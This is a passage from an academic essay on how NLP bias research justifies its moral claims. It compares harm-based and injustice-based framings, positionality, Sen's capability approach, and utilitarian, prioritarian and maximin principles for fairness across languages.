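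Other researchers have made the demand for reasons more manageable. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a critique of how researchers measure gender bias, recommends that they use their choice of measure to explain their motives, by saying which harm it captures, how it captures it, and how a good system would behave differently from a biased one. For the AAE filter, the harm might be the removal of inoffensive posts, and a good filter would remove no more of them from AAE speakers than from anyone else. In *This Prompt is Measuring*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) asked similar questions about 90 existing tests of bias in language models, recording what each was supposed to measure and how.

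### How a reason affects what researchers measure

Research on race illustrates why researchers need to explain why a behaviour is wrong before they measure it. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) found 165 papers in the ACL Anthology that mentioned race or racism. They kept only 79 after removing those that barely discussed it, including 37 that used "racism" or "racist" only as a label for a type of abusive language. None of the 79 examined race in machine translation or coreference resolution, although Blodgett and colleagues had found 28 papers on other forms of bias in those two tasks.

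Most of the researchers treated race as a single fixed label, usually taken from the US census. But "race" can mean how people identify themselves, how others see them, or how they believe others see them, and the right meaning depends on what the researcher is worried about. How others see an applicant's race matters when the worry is that software will reject job applicants whose names sound Black. To study whether software works badly for Black users, researchers need language that Black people have written or spoken rather than a list of names.

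Eleven of the papers still relied on lists of names. Some of these lists come from a 1998 study in which psychology students judged which names were more likely to belong to white or Black Americans. Later researchers seldom discussed whether those judgements suited their own purposes. Such lists also become outdated quickly, since Black and white American children did not have distinctly different names before the 1970s. Field and colleagues argue that it is hard to know what a gap in a model's results between the two sets of names implies, or how far a model without one counts as "debiased".

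### Surveys of more recent papers

Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, checked whether researchers had improved since Blodgett and colleagues' survey. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers added to the ACL Anthology for 2022 for words such as "stereotype", "fairness" and "discrimination", and found 646 papers. Two people read the abstracts and kept 207 papers that seemed to be about unethical behaviour by NLP systems. They drew 50 of these at random and read the introductions, discussions, conclusions and other relevant passages.

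Only 22 of the 50 papers contain even one attempt to explain a moral claim. One of the others presents a test for 16 "harmful stereotypes" without explaining what makes a stereotype harmful. Schulz and colleagues used a generous standard for what counted as an explanation. They accepted a sentence linking biased language models to "structural discrimination" against minorities, although the paper it came from defines neither bias nor structural discrimination.

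Twenty-five papers cited some non-technical work on the subject. Seven of these cited Blodgett and colleagues, but not all seven followed their advice. One cited the critique to support a bare assertion that biased embeddings would cause allocational and representational harms, which is the kind of unexplained claim Blodgett and colleagues had criticised.

In most of the 50 papers, researchers blamed a biased model or biased training data, and in almost all of them, they worked on measuring or removing the bias. Only one paper, on rules for developing and using NLP, made a mainly non-technical contribution.

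Authors who used the terms "allocational harm" or "representational harm" tended to be more explicit about why a system's behaviour was wrong, as did those who wrote about fairness. Schulz and colleagues think this is because both groups had clear literature to draw on. The result favours the harms-based approach, since vague talk of harm may be a bigger problem than the idea of harm itself.

Ghosh and Wilson reviewed papers up to January 2025 and asked the simpler question of whether authors define bias. They found no working definition in 155 papers. Of these, 61 gave examples instead. In the other 94, bias was whatever a formula measured, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of search results. A formula like this can be precise and still leave a reader unsure why the difference matters. Only three of the reviewed papers defined bias with explicit reference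 to Blodgett and colleagues' advice.

Only one survey of this kind seems to be devoted to papers published in 2025. In *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) examined 20 papers on cultural bias, such as a model's tendency to assume Western customs. Bhandari found that 75% defined bias concretely, 45% gave clear normative reasoning, and 60% identified the people directly affected only vaguely or not at all.

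These figures are weak evidence. Bhandari worked alone on a course project and chose papers by relevance until there were enough to analyse. Bhandari's example of clear reasoning is also puzzling. It is a sentence saying that a medical model's persistent preference for Western treatments suggests that biases remain in its training. That describes a behaviour and its likely cause but gives no reason to object to the behaviour. The source paper does give a reason, which is that leaving out African traditional medicine could worsen health inequalities.

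### Claims to help a community

Researchers who work on neglected languages are often eager to give moral reasons, but they have difficulty showing that their software would serve the purpose they describe. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) opens with a parody of such work, in which a new benchmark (a standard test for software) will bring "linguistic justice" to the neglected speakers of English.

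One study examined the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and on languages with little data. In 55% of the papers, the authors said they wanted to serve a particular community, and in 48% they hoped to reduce inequality more broadly. In 42%, they supported such claims weakly, with things like anecdotes, warnings of a threat, or citations of their own work. Authors who cited anything to show that their plans were feasible usually cited an earlier NLP paper. A researcher might cite an NLP paper on endangered languages to justify building a benchmark, but even if the language is in danger, that doesn't show that a benchmark will lead more parents to speak it to their children.

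Ousidhoum and colleagues also paired ten of these papers with ten about English or Chinese on the same technical tasks. Researchers working on neglected languages more often promised wide social benefits, such as disaster relief or an easing of ethnic tensions, while those working on English and Chinese mostly promised better performance. The researchers may not be at fault for this difference, because reviewers may expect more justification for work on a language other than English. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest asking whether a researcher would make such a claim in the same form about a language with plenty of data and, if not, what justifies the difference.

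A researcher who exaggerates how urgently a community needs a speech recogniser is speaking for people who may have other priorities. Researchers who belong to the community can make the same mistake, because a professor in the capital and a farmer may share a language but want different things from software.

The abstract of *Beyond Good Intentions* suggests a bleaker picture than its appendix, which records that 85% of the papers had an "explicit pathway to impact", meaning that their authors clearly stated what they were building and what it was for. The evidence in those papers may still be weak, since researchers can state a purpose clearly without showing that their work achieves it. The categories are also hard to interpret, because the coders put 99% of the same papers in a category for work that its authors justify as science, without linking it to wider social benefits. The 100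 papers were not a random sample. Ousidhoum and colleagues started with well-known studies and searched for words related to "revival" and "decolonisation", which would tend to turn up the most ambitious claims.

### How far the surveys can be compared

It is tempting to line up the figures and ask whether the field is improving. The table shows why that won't work.

| Survey | Papers | What the coders looked for | Result |
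|---|---|---|---|
| Blodgett and colleagues | 146, all they could find up to May 2020 | A vague or missing motive | 16% |
| | | No apparent moral concern | 32% |
| Schulz and colleagues | 50 drawn at random from 207 for 2022 | At least one attempt to explain a moral claim | 44% |
| *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* | 189 from four venues, 2014 to January 2025 | A definition of bias in words | 18% |
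| Bhandari | 20 chosen by hand, from 2025 | Clear normative reasoning | 45% |

Suppose some researchers say they want to reduce stereotyping but don't explain why. Blodgett and colleagues would record a clear motive, while Schulz and colleagues would record an unexplained moral claim. The same paper would therefore count in the field's favour in 2020 and against it in 2022. The 18% measures something different from both, since someone who defines bias carefully may still give no reason for objecting to it.

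The 2022 figure of 44% is also imprecise, because with only 50 papers, chance alone could have moved it by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Schulz and colleagues covered a single year and a single archive, which leaves out conferences such as FAccT, where researchers may prefer to send work with a strong ethical argument. They also had to replace 14 of the papers they first drew because those papers didn't fit their criteria. This probably raised the share of papers with an explanation, since most papers of this kind mentioned social impact in the abstract and never returned to it.

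These surveys come from a narrow group of researchers. Su Lin Blodgett worked on the 2020 survey, the survey of race and the review of 90 bias tests, and both Schulz and colleagues and Bhandari set out to follow up the 2020 critique. None of the surveys comes from a sceptic, and none measures how often engineers in other fields explain why the problems they work on matter. Still, Schulz and colleagues used a random sample and a generous standard, and they found no explanation in more than half of the papers. That result would have to be far off for researchers in the field to usually give their reasons.

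### Whether engineers need to argue about ethics

An engineer might reply that researchers don't need to explain why a system's behaviour is wrong. A chemist who improves a test for lead in drinking water doesn't have to argue that poisoning children is wrong, because everyone agrees that it is. Readers want to know whether the test works. NLP researchers could likewise leave the ethics to philosophers and work on reducing the error rate for African American English (AAE).

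Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, report colleagues' reasons for not discussing ethics in their papers. Some felt unqualified ("what do I know about ethics?"). Others thought that everything worth saying had already been said, or that their work was too theoretical to raise ethical issues. One researcher asked a supervisor about it, and he laughed. Lack of space is a poor excuse, at least at the 2021 conference they studied, where the organisers allowed extra space for ethics beyond the page limit.

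Schulz and colleagues accept that people who write code will mostly propose technical solutions. But they argue that the field also includes the study of how NLP affects society, and that somebody in it should do the work that engineers can't. They suspect that the field's vocabulary contributes to its narrow focus, and would replace "harm" with "injustice" as its central term.

The comparison with lead also fails where people disagree about what is wrong. Chemists know what they are trying to detect before they design the test, but in research on bias, the choice of what to detect often depends on why the behaviour is considered wrong, as it does with the different meanings of race. Researchers who report that a dictation program makes twice as many errors with one dialect can reasonably leave readers to judge how much that matters. Those who say they have "debiased" a model are claiming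 to have put something right, and they should explain what it was, which would often take only a couple of sentences and a good citation.

Ethics review may prompt authors to say more about harms. Of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021, the field's main conference, 90 had a section on ethics. Authors discussed possible harms in 69% of the sections that had gone through ethics review, compared with 43% of the others. For harms to vulnerable groups, the figures were 38% and 12%. Part of the difference must come from selection, because reviewers flagged the papers that worried them. Benotti and Blackburn recorded only whether authors mentioned a topic, not how well they discussed it. A fifth of the sections mentioned neither benefits nor harms, and most of these were disclaimers, for example that the work carried no risks or that the annotators had received fair pay. Benotti and Blackburn doubt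 that making the sections compulsory would be useful, and worry that supervisors will end up teaching students to write them to a template, like the acknowledgements.

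## The argument for injustice in place of harm

Schulz and colleagues want "injustice" to replace "harm" because they think either can occur without the other. They take this idea from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who wrote about what the criminal law may punish. For Feinberg, harming people means setting back their interests, and wronging them means treating them unjustly. If harm and injustice can occur separately, a list of a system's harms may leave out some injustices and include some effects that give nobody grounds for complaint.

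### Harms and wrongs

Feinberg explains in *Harm and Self-Interest* that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by what happens to it. Health and enough money to live on are "welfare interests" because people need them whatever else they care about. Other interests are long-term goals, such as writing a book or raising a family. Wanting something isn't enough to give someone an interest in it. Football fans who haven't bet on a match may badly want their team to win, but a defeat only disappoints them. By this test, a voice assistant that plays the wrong song has probably only annoyed its user, while one that fails to recognise a call for help has harmed the caller.

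A person can be harmed without feeling hurt. *Taming the Beast*, Henberg's review of Feinberg's book *Harm to Others* (1984), gives the example of damage to a person's reputation that the person never hears about. Job applicants may likewise never learn that software marked them down for their accents.

To say that someone's interests have been set back, we need a baseline to compare against. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, imagines a woman called Sue drowning in a lake while a boat approaches. If the person in the boat turns away, Sue is no worse off than she was a minute earlier, so perhaps he hasn't harmed her. But she is much worse off than people normally are. According to Henberg, Feinberg measures from a "normative baseline", roughly how well Sue ought to be faring. A rescuer returns her to that baseline, whereas someone who gives a stranger a hundred dollars raises the stranger above it.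 On this view, refusing an easy rescue harms Sue.

To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, usually by violating their rights without justification. People who injure an attacker in self-defence harm him without wronging him. A stranger wrongs you by napping in your bed while you are out, even if they leave everything clean and it is hard to say what you have lost. Feinberg thought such harmless wrongs were rare.

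### A rule for designers

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, apply the distinction to software. They observe that most articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm", and that those that define it tend to borrow from Feinberg.

Critics of the harms-based approach give the example of a company that uses an automated system to decide whom to lay off. If the system picks an employee for good reasons, the employee may suffer serious harm, but the company has done no wrong. Software that calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient also does physical harm without wronging anyone. Such harms may still call for a remedy.

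They adapt a case from John Banja to illustrate a wrong without a harm. A qualified job seeker applies to two companies. Company A's software rejects the application because the applicant belongs to a legally protected group. The job seeker has always disliked Company A and never intended to work there, and gladly accepts an offer from Company B. The job seeker has lost nothing, but Company A has still discriminated. The same could happen to a speaker of African American English (AAE) who already has a better offer when interview software marks them down for grammar. Auditors who asked such applicants what they had lost by being rejected would find no harm to record.

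One could reply that the job seeker did lose something. Cohen holds that a visitor who starts making an unwelcome speech in your home sets back your interest in controlling what happens there. Perhaps job seekers similarly have an interest in fair consideration, even from companies they dislike. If we count interests this generously, almost no wrongs are harmless. But an interest in fair consideration is an interest in just treatment, so we would have to know what justice requires before we could identify this kind of harm.

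Another of Diberardino and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A hospital system's software used the past cost of patients' care as a sign of how ill they were, so it assigned too little extra care to Black patients. Diberardino and colleagues say the software also wronged the white patients who benefited, because it treated them unjustly too. But those patients seem to have nothing to complain about on their own behalf. If an unjust system wrongs everyone it affects, we can no longer identify its victims by asking whom it wronged.

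Designers can rarely satisfy every interest at once, and Diberardino and colleagues offer a rule for choosing. Under this rule, designers should first avoid harms that are also wrongs, then harms that are systematic and reasonably foreseeable. If a moderation filter makes as many errors with posts in African American English as with posts about boxing, designers should first correct the errors affecting African American English.

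Diberardino and colleagues add a much stricter rule, that nobody should create a system that can reasonably be expected to wrong people. Developers of speech recognisers already know that their products make more errors with African American English (AAE). If that gap wrongs AAE speakers, the rule would seem to keep most speech recognisers off the market, including those that people with disabilities depend on. The rule might permit these products if a gap counted as a wrong only above a certain size, or only when developers had made no serious effort to close it. But it would then need a threshold, which the paper doesn't supply.

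### The argument in five steps

Diberardino and colleagues want researchers to keep both ideas and distinguish them. Schulz and colleagues want injustice to become the main one. Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. Bias is not a moral notion. Measuring a bias doesn't show that a system has wronged anyone, or why.
2. Harm is not sufficient for discrimination. A falling coconut harms the person it hits, and a lawful punishment harms an offender, but neither is discrimination.
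3. Harm is not necessary for discrimination, which can occur when nobody is clearly worse off.
4. Talk of harm directs attention to what a system does to its user, and away from the social practices that surround them both.
5. Discrimination is wrong because it is unjust. Researchers should therefore make injustice their central notion and keep "harm" for damage and suffering.

The argument starts from a commitment to democracy, in which everyone should have equal rights and equal opportunities to take part. Its account of injustice comes from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. In her view, social practices in a just society enable people to think critically about what they value and to pursue it. Practices also create a structure, which is a network of social positions and the relations between them, such as teacher and pupil or employer and applicant. *Structural injustice* occurs when practices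 distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or organise people in ways that are unjust, harmful or wrong. It becomes *systemic* when a complex system maintains the unjust structure, adapts to changes, and shapes people's identities to fit.

Injustice can occur without malice. According to the abstract of Haslanger's *Systemic and Structural Injustice* (2022), people who are fluent in their society's practices reproduce its systems, often without knowing or meaning to.

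The treatment of AAE fits this description well, and everyone involved could be well-meaning. People who learned at school that standard English is correct later label examples for software, and some of them mistake AAE's regular grammar for carelessness or rudeness. Speakers such as the Gulf Coast respondent with the "white voice" adapt to the resulting software, so developers see no reason to change it.

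### The Kenyan workers

To support the third step, Schulz and colleagues cite Kenyan workers who earned about two dollars an hour removing toxic content from ChatGPT's output. They say the job is well paid locally (they write "Angola", apparently by mistake), so it would be hard to argue that it harmed the workers economically. Reading the material may have damaged some of them psychologically, but Schulz and colleagues argue that the work would be unjust even if it hadn't, because it grew out of colonial exploitation and an unfair distribution of opportunities. If a company offered the workers free therapy, the injustice could still remain.

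The example shows only that the workers suffer no economic harm relative to local wages, for which Schulz and colleagues give no figures, so it doesn't quite show injustice without harm. The workers earn more than they otherwise would have, but they may earn far less than they should. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that leaving people worse off than they should be is also a way of harming them. By that standard, an employer can harm workers with a job that improves their lives. Feinberg relied on a similar baseline to explain why the person in the boat harms Sue.

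Defenders of the harms-based approach can therefore count the low pay as a harm, but only by relying on a theory of justice, since saying what the workers should have earned requires some view of fair pay. The example does not prove the third step, but it gives some support to the conclusion, because defenders must judge the pay unjust before they can judge it harmful.

It also isn't clear that this is discrimination. Schulz and colleagues define discrimination as treating people differently in a way that is morally wrong, but they don't say whom the company treated better. They might mean Americans, who would expect more money for the same task. Even then, most people would call low pay for everyone in a poor country exploitation rather than discrimination. It would look more like discrimination if the company had paid Kenyans less than others doing the same job in the same place. Banja's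 job seeker is a better example for the third step, because Company A clearly discriminated and the job seeker lost little or nothing.

### What Feinberg meant by "harm"

The second step is a problem because Feinberg used "harm" in two senses. One covers any setback to an interest, while the other is much the same as wronging someone. He combined the two when he discussed the harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's freedom in order to prevent harm to others. Cohen quotes his statement that only "setbacks of interest that are wrongs, and wrongs that are setbacks to interest" should count as harms.

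If harm means a wrongful setback to interests, neither a coconut nor a just punishment harms anyone. Diberardino and colleagues criticise two earlier papers for defining algorithmic harm this way, but the definition is close to Feinberg's own wording. The usual definition of allocational harm is similar, since it requires that a system *unfairly* withhold resources or opportunities. Researchers who use that definition can reasonably reply to the second step of the argument that they never meant to include cases like the coconut.

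Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, note that lawyers could instead use "harm" for the setback alone and require separately that the conduct be wrongful. This seems better for NLP. When "harm" already includes the wrong, researchers can report a harm and feel they have finished, whereas a separate condition lets them see that they still have to explain why the conduct was wrongful.

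Feinberg's restriction was also meant for criminal law, where there are good reasons to leave harmless wrongs unpunished. Colleagues, customers and conference reviewers can object to conduct that courts shouldn't punish. So the restriction gives companies no excuse to ignore wrongs like the one Banja describes.

### Whether the word "harm" narrows attention

The fourth step is mistaken as a claim about what "harm" means. Taxonomies of harm already include damage to whole societies, and the man Israeli police arrested over his mistranslated greeting wasn't using the translator. Diberardino and colleagues cite a legal definition of harm that covers setbacks to the interests of "a person, entity or society". Even Haslanger (2024), in the abstract of *Social Structures as a Site for Injustice*, writes of "structural harm" alongside structural injustice.

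The fourth step more accurately describes what researchers do. In the papers Schulz and colleagues sampled, nearly all the harms came from a system's output, and only one paper mentioned harm to people while the system was being made. Schulz and colleagues compare this focus on output to blaming racism on individuals' prejudiced attitudes. A model with bad training data then resembles a person with a bad upbringing, and the obvious remedy is to correct the individual. Haslanger (2015), in *Social structure, narrative and explanation*, makes a similar complaint about implicit bias, the unconscious associations many people have about social groups. She argues that explaining injustice by implicit bias alone is inadequate and fails to draw attention to what is morally at stake.

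Markl describes how employers use language technology to track and assess people whose work consists of talking and writing, including call-centre staff. If the software scores some accents too low and its developers fix this, the staff will get equally accurate scores. But their employer will still be monitoring every call, and they may have had no say in whether they are monitored. Someone who studied only the software's errors would think the problem was solved.

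Adopting the word "injustice" might not widen anyone's view, however. The papers about fairness in Schulz and colleagues' sample explained their moral claims better than most, but they concentrated almost entirely on mathematical formulas and ignored the social processes. "Fairness" is close in meaning to "justice", and researchers still turned it into something to calculate, so they could do the same with "injustice".

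Schulz and colleagues use facial recognition to show that accurate, "debiased" software can still serve an oppressive system, for instance by helping the authorities to track a minority. This strong point applies equally to speech recognition and translation. Yet they explain the danger by saying that better data "might even increase harm for a minority". The word "harm" was adequate in this case, which is another reason to doubt that "injustice" should replace it.

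They also say that facial recognition is inherently unjust because it relies on features that include skin colour. That conclusion seems hasty. The same reasoning would make it unjust to use software that detects African American English to send callers to a more suitable speech recogniser, because the software sorts people by dialect. Whether it is unjust surely depends on what the company does with the result and whether the callers would accept it.

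### Is "injustice" any clearer?

Schulz and colleagues accept that people disagree about injustice at least as much as about bias. They expect this disagreement to make researchers think more deeply, but they have no evidence for this. One paper in their sample left "structural discrimination" undefined, which suggests that researchers can use the vocabulary of injustice as loosely as that of bias.

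Haslanger's definition doesn't remove the difficulty. It counts a structure as unjust if, among other things, it organises people in ways that are "unjust/harmful/wrong". We therefore need to know already what is unjust, and harm is one of the things that can make a structure unjust. Haslanger (2023), in *Situated Knowledge and Situated Values*, confirms that she uses "injustice" very broadly, to include social harms as well as social wrongs. If NLP researchers adopted her usage, they would be putting harm in a larger category rather than replacing it. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, makes the related objection that another philosopher, Maeve McKeown, does a lot to explain the word "structural" but takes the meaning of "injustice" for granted.

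Another approach tries to avoid a fixed definition. In a 2021 paper on algorithmic injustice, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane proposes *relational ethics*, which understands people through their relationships rather than as separate individuals. She argues that developers should start with the communities a system affects most, and treat ethics more as a habit of asking questions than as a method to apply. Diberardino and colleagues quote her warning that intuitive ideas of harm are "poorly equipped to recognize injustice and oppression". Birhane wants researchers to examine the assumptions built into datasets, past and present injustices, and differences in power.

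Diberardino and colleagues discuss two examples that show why relationships matter. A cook who cuts a finger has been harmed but probably not wronged, unless the kitchen was a dangerous place to work. A medical system that gives a diagnosis without an explanation may not harm most patients, but patients whom doctors have treated badly because of their race may see the missing explanation as further mistreatment and stop following medical advice. Because the software's output is the same for both groups, no test of the software alone could reveal this difference, and developers would have to talk to patients.

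Relational ethics is useful for finding wrongs that outsiders overlook. It is less useful when people in the same community disagree. AAE speakers, for example, may disagree about whether a chatbot should reply in AAE. Listening to them will reveal the disagreement, but the company must still decide what the chatbot will do.

### From bias to positionality

Murray-Rust and colleagues propose replacing the other familiar word, "bias", with *positionality* when discussing large language models. The term comes from feminist theories of knowledge and means the social position from which someone sees and speaks. Murray-Rust and colleagues think "bias" works well enough for decisions such as hiring, where a law or a benchmark supplies a standard. But people who ask a chatbot for a story or for advice have no agreed standard for judging the reply.

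Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a language model's words always come from a particular standpoint. Developers choose a particular collection of text, particular people rate the model's answers, and the company that deploys it adds instructions that users usually can't see. The conversation itself then influences what the model says. Companies, by contrast, tend to present their models as neutral, and one scholar has suggested that models offer something like a view from everywhere, because they contain representations of so many social identities.

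They would examine who made each of these layers, what the makers intended and what the layer does. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful content, but the filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Researchers who asked only whether a finished model was biased might never trace the problem to that decision.

Murray-Rust and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they have taken an idea developed by and for marginalised people and applied it to corporate products. Feminist scholars used the idea to explain why others gave too little credit to what Black women know, whereas they want to use it to explain why people give too much credit to chatbots. Murray-Rust and colleagues also accept that a model has no life experience and can't answer for its words. They are describing how people treat its output, often as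 if someone were speaking.

A practical difficulty is that a model's position changes with context. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the context explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a test of political views. A company could publish an honest account of its model's outlook that no longer applied once a customer changed the instructions.

The larger difficulty is that every model has a position, so a model can't be faulted just for having one. It would be better if a company openly admitted making standard English its chatbot's default, because people could challenge the choice more easily. But they would still need a reason to think the choice wrong, just as they would if they called it a bias.

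### What an engineer could do

Engineers may feel that this argument leaves them with nothing to do. They can collect more recordings if a speech recogniser makes too many errors with AAE, but it is not obvious what they should do if the fault lies in schools, employers and centuries of racism. Schulz and colleagues dismiss therapy sessions for the Kenyan workers as a band-aid without saying what the company should have done instead, though higher pay would be an obvious start.

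In Oxford Political Review's *Overcoming Injustice* (2025), Haslanger says that individuals sometimes make a difference but that collective action is the best bet. According to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's summary of one of her lectures, an account of how practices make up structures should help to find "leverage points" for social change. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, objects to the idea that structures only hold people back, so that change has to come from outside them. People's actions get their social meaning from the structures they act within. One consequence of this view, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *What is Structural Injustice?*, is that the effect of a single act depends on whether other people take it up. If an engineer quietly refuses to build a dialect detector for the police, a colleague will probably build it, but a public refusal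 might start an argument that leads a professional body to change its rules.

Schulz and colleagues look for ways to bring about change within their own field. NLP researchers are under pressure to publish, get into conferences and win funding, and those in industry face commercial demands as well. But the research community decides what counts as good science, so it could reward different work. A conference might, for example, give as much credit for a study of how call-centre staff live with monitoring software as for a small gain in the software's accuracy.

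Engineers have more direct control over some leverage points, such as the instructions that tell annotators which posts to label as offensive. Beliefs about "bad" English enter software partly through these instructions. An engineer who thinks only about error rates might hire more annotators to follow the same instructions, but thinking about structural injustice would give them reason to rewrite the instructions with people who speak AAE.

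## Frameworks built on theories of justice

Engineers who rewrite an annotation guide with speakers of African American English (AAE) still need some idea of what they owe those speakers, and calling the present treatment unjust doesn't tell them. Researchers have borrowed four answers from philosophy: that people are owed real opportunities, a fair share of what technology provides, access to public life whatever language they use, or a chance to be understood in their own terms. The answers overlap, but companies that accepted different ones might fund different projects.

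### What people are able to do

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the capability approach in the 1970s because he thought economists and philosophers were wrong to judge how well off people were by their resources, such as income, or by their happiness. A wheelchair user with the same income as someone else can enter fewer buildings, and has less left for other things after paying for the chair. But if the wheelchair user is easily pleased and the other person is not, equalising their happiness could mean giving more to the person who needs less. Happiness is also a poor measure because people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope.

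Sen proposed looking instead at what people can do and be. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished, and a *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She lacks the capability to vote. A neighbour who has a car but stays at home has the capability but not the functioning. The car and the distance are *conversion factors*, the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether people can turn a right or a resource into a functioning.

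In 2024, NLP researchers proposed using Sen's capability approach for communities the field has neglected. They worried that developers would export software built for English, along with tests of its harms, without finding out what those communities needed. Their two main questions were whether a community has the capability to use a technology and what other technologies it could use. To answer the first, researchers would ask what prevents people from using the technology, what conversion factors they have, and what they can already do, individually and together. To answer the second, they would ask what the community needs and what other, unmeasured harms it faces.

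An invented example shows how the questions work. A charity sets up a telephone service that answers spoken questions about pregnancy and children's illnesses, in a language that few of its speakers write. The software correctly recognises 95% of spoken test questions, which is very good. But the service sends its answers by text message, which most callers can't read. Most households share one phone, which the husband usually keeps. A woman who wants to ask about contraception may never be alone with the phone, and her husband can see which number she called.

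Literacy, privacy and control of the phone are all conversion factors, and none affects the error rate. A better recogniser would not help this woman. The charity could have the service speak its answers and could put a phone in a private room at the clinic. The second question might lead to a different project. Perhaps people would rather record a question for a nurse, or perhaps the clinic has run out of the medicine that the service keeps recommending.

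The difference between a capability and a functioning also affects how the charity judges its results. Suppose two-thirds of the women never call. If they would rather ask the midwife, they have the capability and have chosen not to use it, so the service hasn't failed them. If they are afraid that someone will overhear, they lack the capability and the service has failed them. The call statistics are the same in both cases, so the charity has to talk to women who don't call to find out why.

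Sen's wheelchair example suggests asking both whether people can use a technology and what they must give up to get the same result as others. The Gulf Coast respondent who puts on a "white voice" for Siri can use it, so a designer who asked only the first question would record a success.

A well-known difficulty with the approach is deciding which capabilities matter. People have countless capabilities, and most are trivial, such as the Stanford entry's example of being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten, and argues that governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) declines to supply a "fixed and final" list and leaves the selection to public discussion in each context. The NLP proposal follows Sen, so that researchers don't impose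 their own priorities.

Public discussion could easily overlook contraception in the invented example if men and older women speak for the village, since younger women who have learned to expect little may not raise it. Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, point out that people with little experience of language technology also find it hard to say which tools they would want. They suggest borrowing methods from economics, such as asking people how much they would pay for a feature. That seems risky here, because a poor woman may offer very little for something she badly needs.

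Nussbaum's list includes bodily health, so it would put the women's needs on the agenda whoever came to the meeting. But the charity could not learn from any general list that it should put a phone in a private room. Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, argues that it is counterproductive to make philosophers and the public compete to choose which capabilities matter. Gialdini (2026), in *Identifying language-based capabilities*, treats human rights as evidence of what the public already agrees on, and starts with life and physical security, health and education. The most workable answer seems to be for a charity to treat these as a minimum and let the people it serves decide the rest.

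Lists of this kind fit individual goods better than shared ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* includes individualism among the criticisms of Sen. The criticism has some force for language, since a person cannot hold a conversation in a language that everyone else has stopped using.

### Fair shares between languages

Sen's questions can help a charity serve one community, but they are less useful to a company that must choose between communities. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) studied such a choice in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* Developers train a multilingual model on text in 100 or more languages, teach it a task using examples in one of them, usually English, and then use it for the same task in the others. If one model does better than its rival in ten of the 15 languages tested, worse in three and equally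 well in two, it isn't obvious which model is better.

Researchers hope to build a model that does at least as well as its rivals in every language. When they can't, they usually compare models by their average scores. Choudhury and Deshpande found no formal justification for this practice, which they call utilitarian because utilitarians aim for the greatest total benefit. An egalitarian would insist on equal scores instead, but the easiest way to achieve them may be to lower the model's performance in the best-served languages.

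Two principles between these give special importance to the people who have least. *Prioritarians* give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone worse off, but they still add benefits up, so a large enough gain for better-off people can outweigh a loss to worse-off people. Under *maximin*, only the position of the worst off matters. Maximin is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off members of society. Choudhury and Deshpande use "prioritarian" and "Rawlsian" more or less interchangeably, but the two principles can lead to opposite decisions.

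Suppose a company can afford only one of two projects (this example is also invented). The first would raise the usefulness of software for language A, which has 10 million speakers, from 0.80 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The second would raise it for language B, which has 100,000 speakers, from 0.10 to 0.40.

A utilitarian multiplies each gain by the number of people who receive it. The total is 10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000 for A and 100,000 × 0.30 = 30,000 for B, so a utilitarian would choose A. A prioritarian might take the square root of each score before adding, which gives more weight to gains near the bottom. Each speaker of A then gains about 0.0275 and each speaker of B about 0.316, for totals of roughly 275,000 and 32,000, so A is still the better choice. Under maximin, the company should choose B, because improving A would leave the worst-off people at 0.10.

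The results change if the company counts each language once, however many people speak it:

| Principle | If each speaker counts once | If each language counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | A (500,000 against 30,000) | B (0.30 against 0.05) |
| Priority by square root | A (about 275,000 against 32,000) | B (about 0.316 against 0.028) |
| Maximin | B (lowest score rises to 0.40) | B (lowest score rises to 0.40) |

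So the choice of unit can matter more than the choice of principle. Giving priority to the worst off also doesn't settle the company's decision without specifying how much priority they get. A prioritarian could replace the square root with a formula that favours low scores more strongly, such as minus one divided by the score. B would then win narrowly, by 750,000 to about 735,000, even if every speaker counted once.

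Choudhury and Deshpande count languages rather than people because existing tests measure how well a model handles a language, not how much its speakers gain. They note that for some communities a predictive keyboard might be worth far more than software that labels parts of speech. The ordinary average across languages, which they call utilitarian, would favour B in the example, while a utilitarian who counted people would choose A. *Assessing Multilingual Fairness in Pre-trained Multimodal Representations* (2021) also treats language as "the recipient of fairness".

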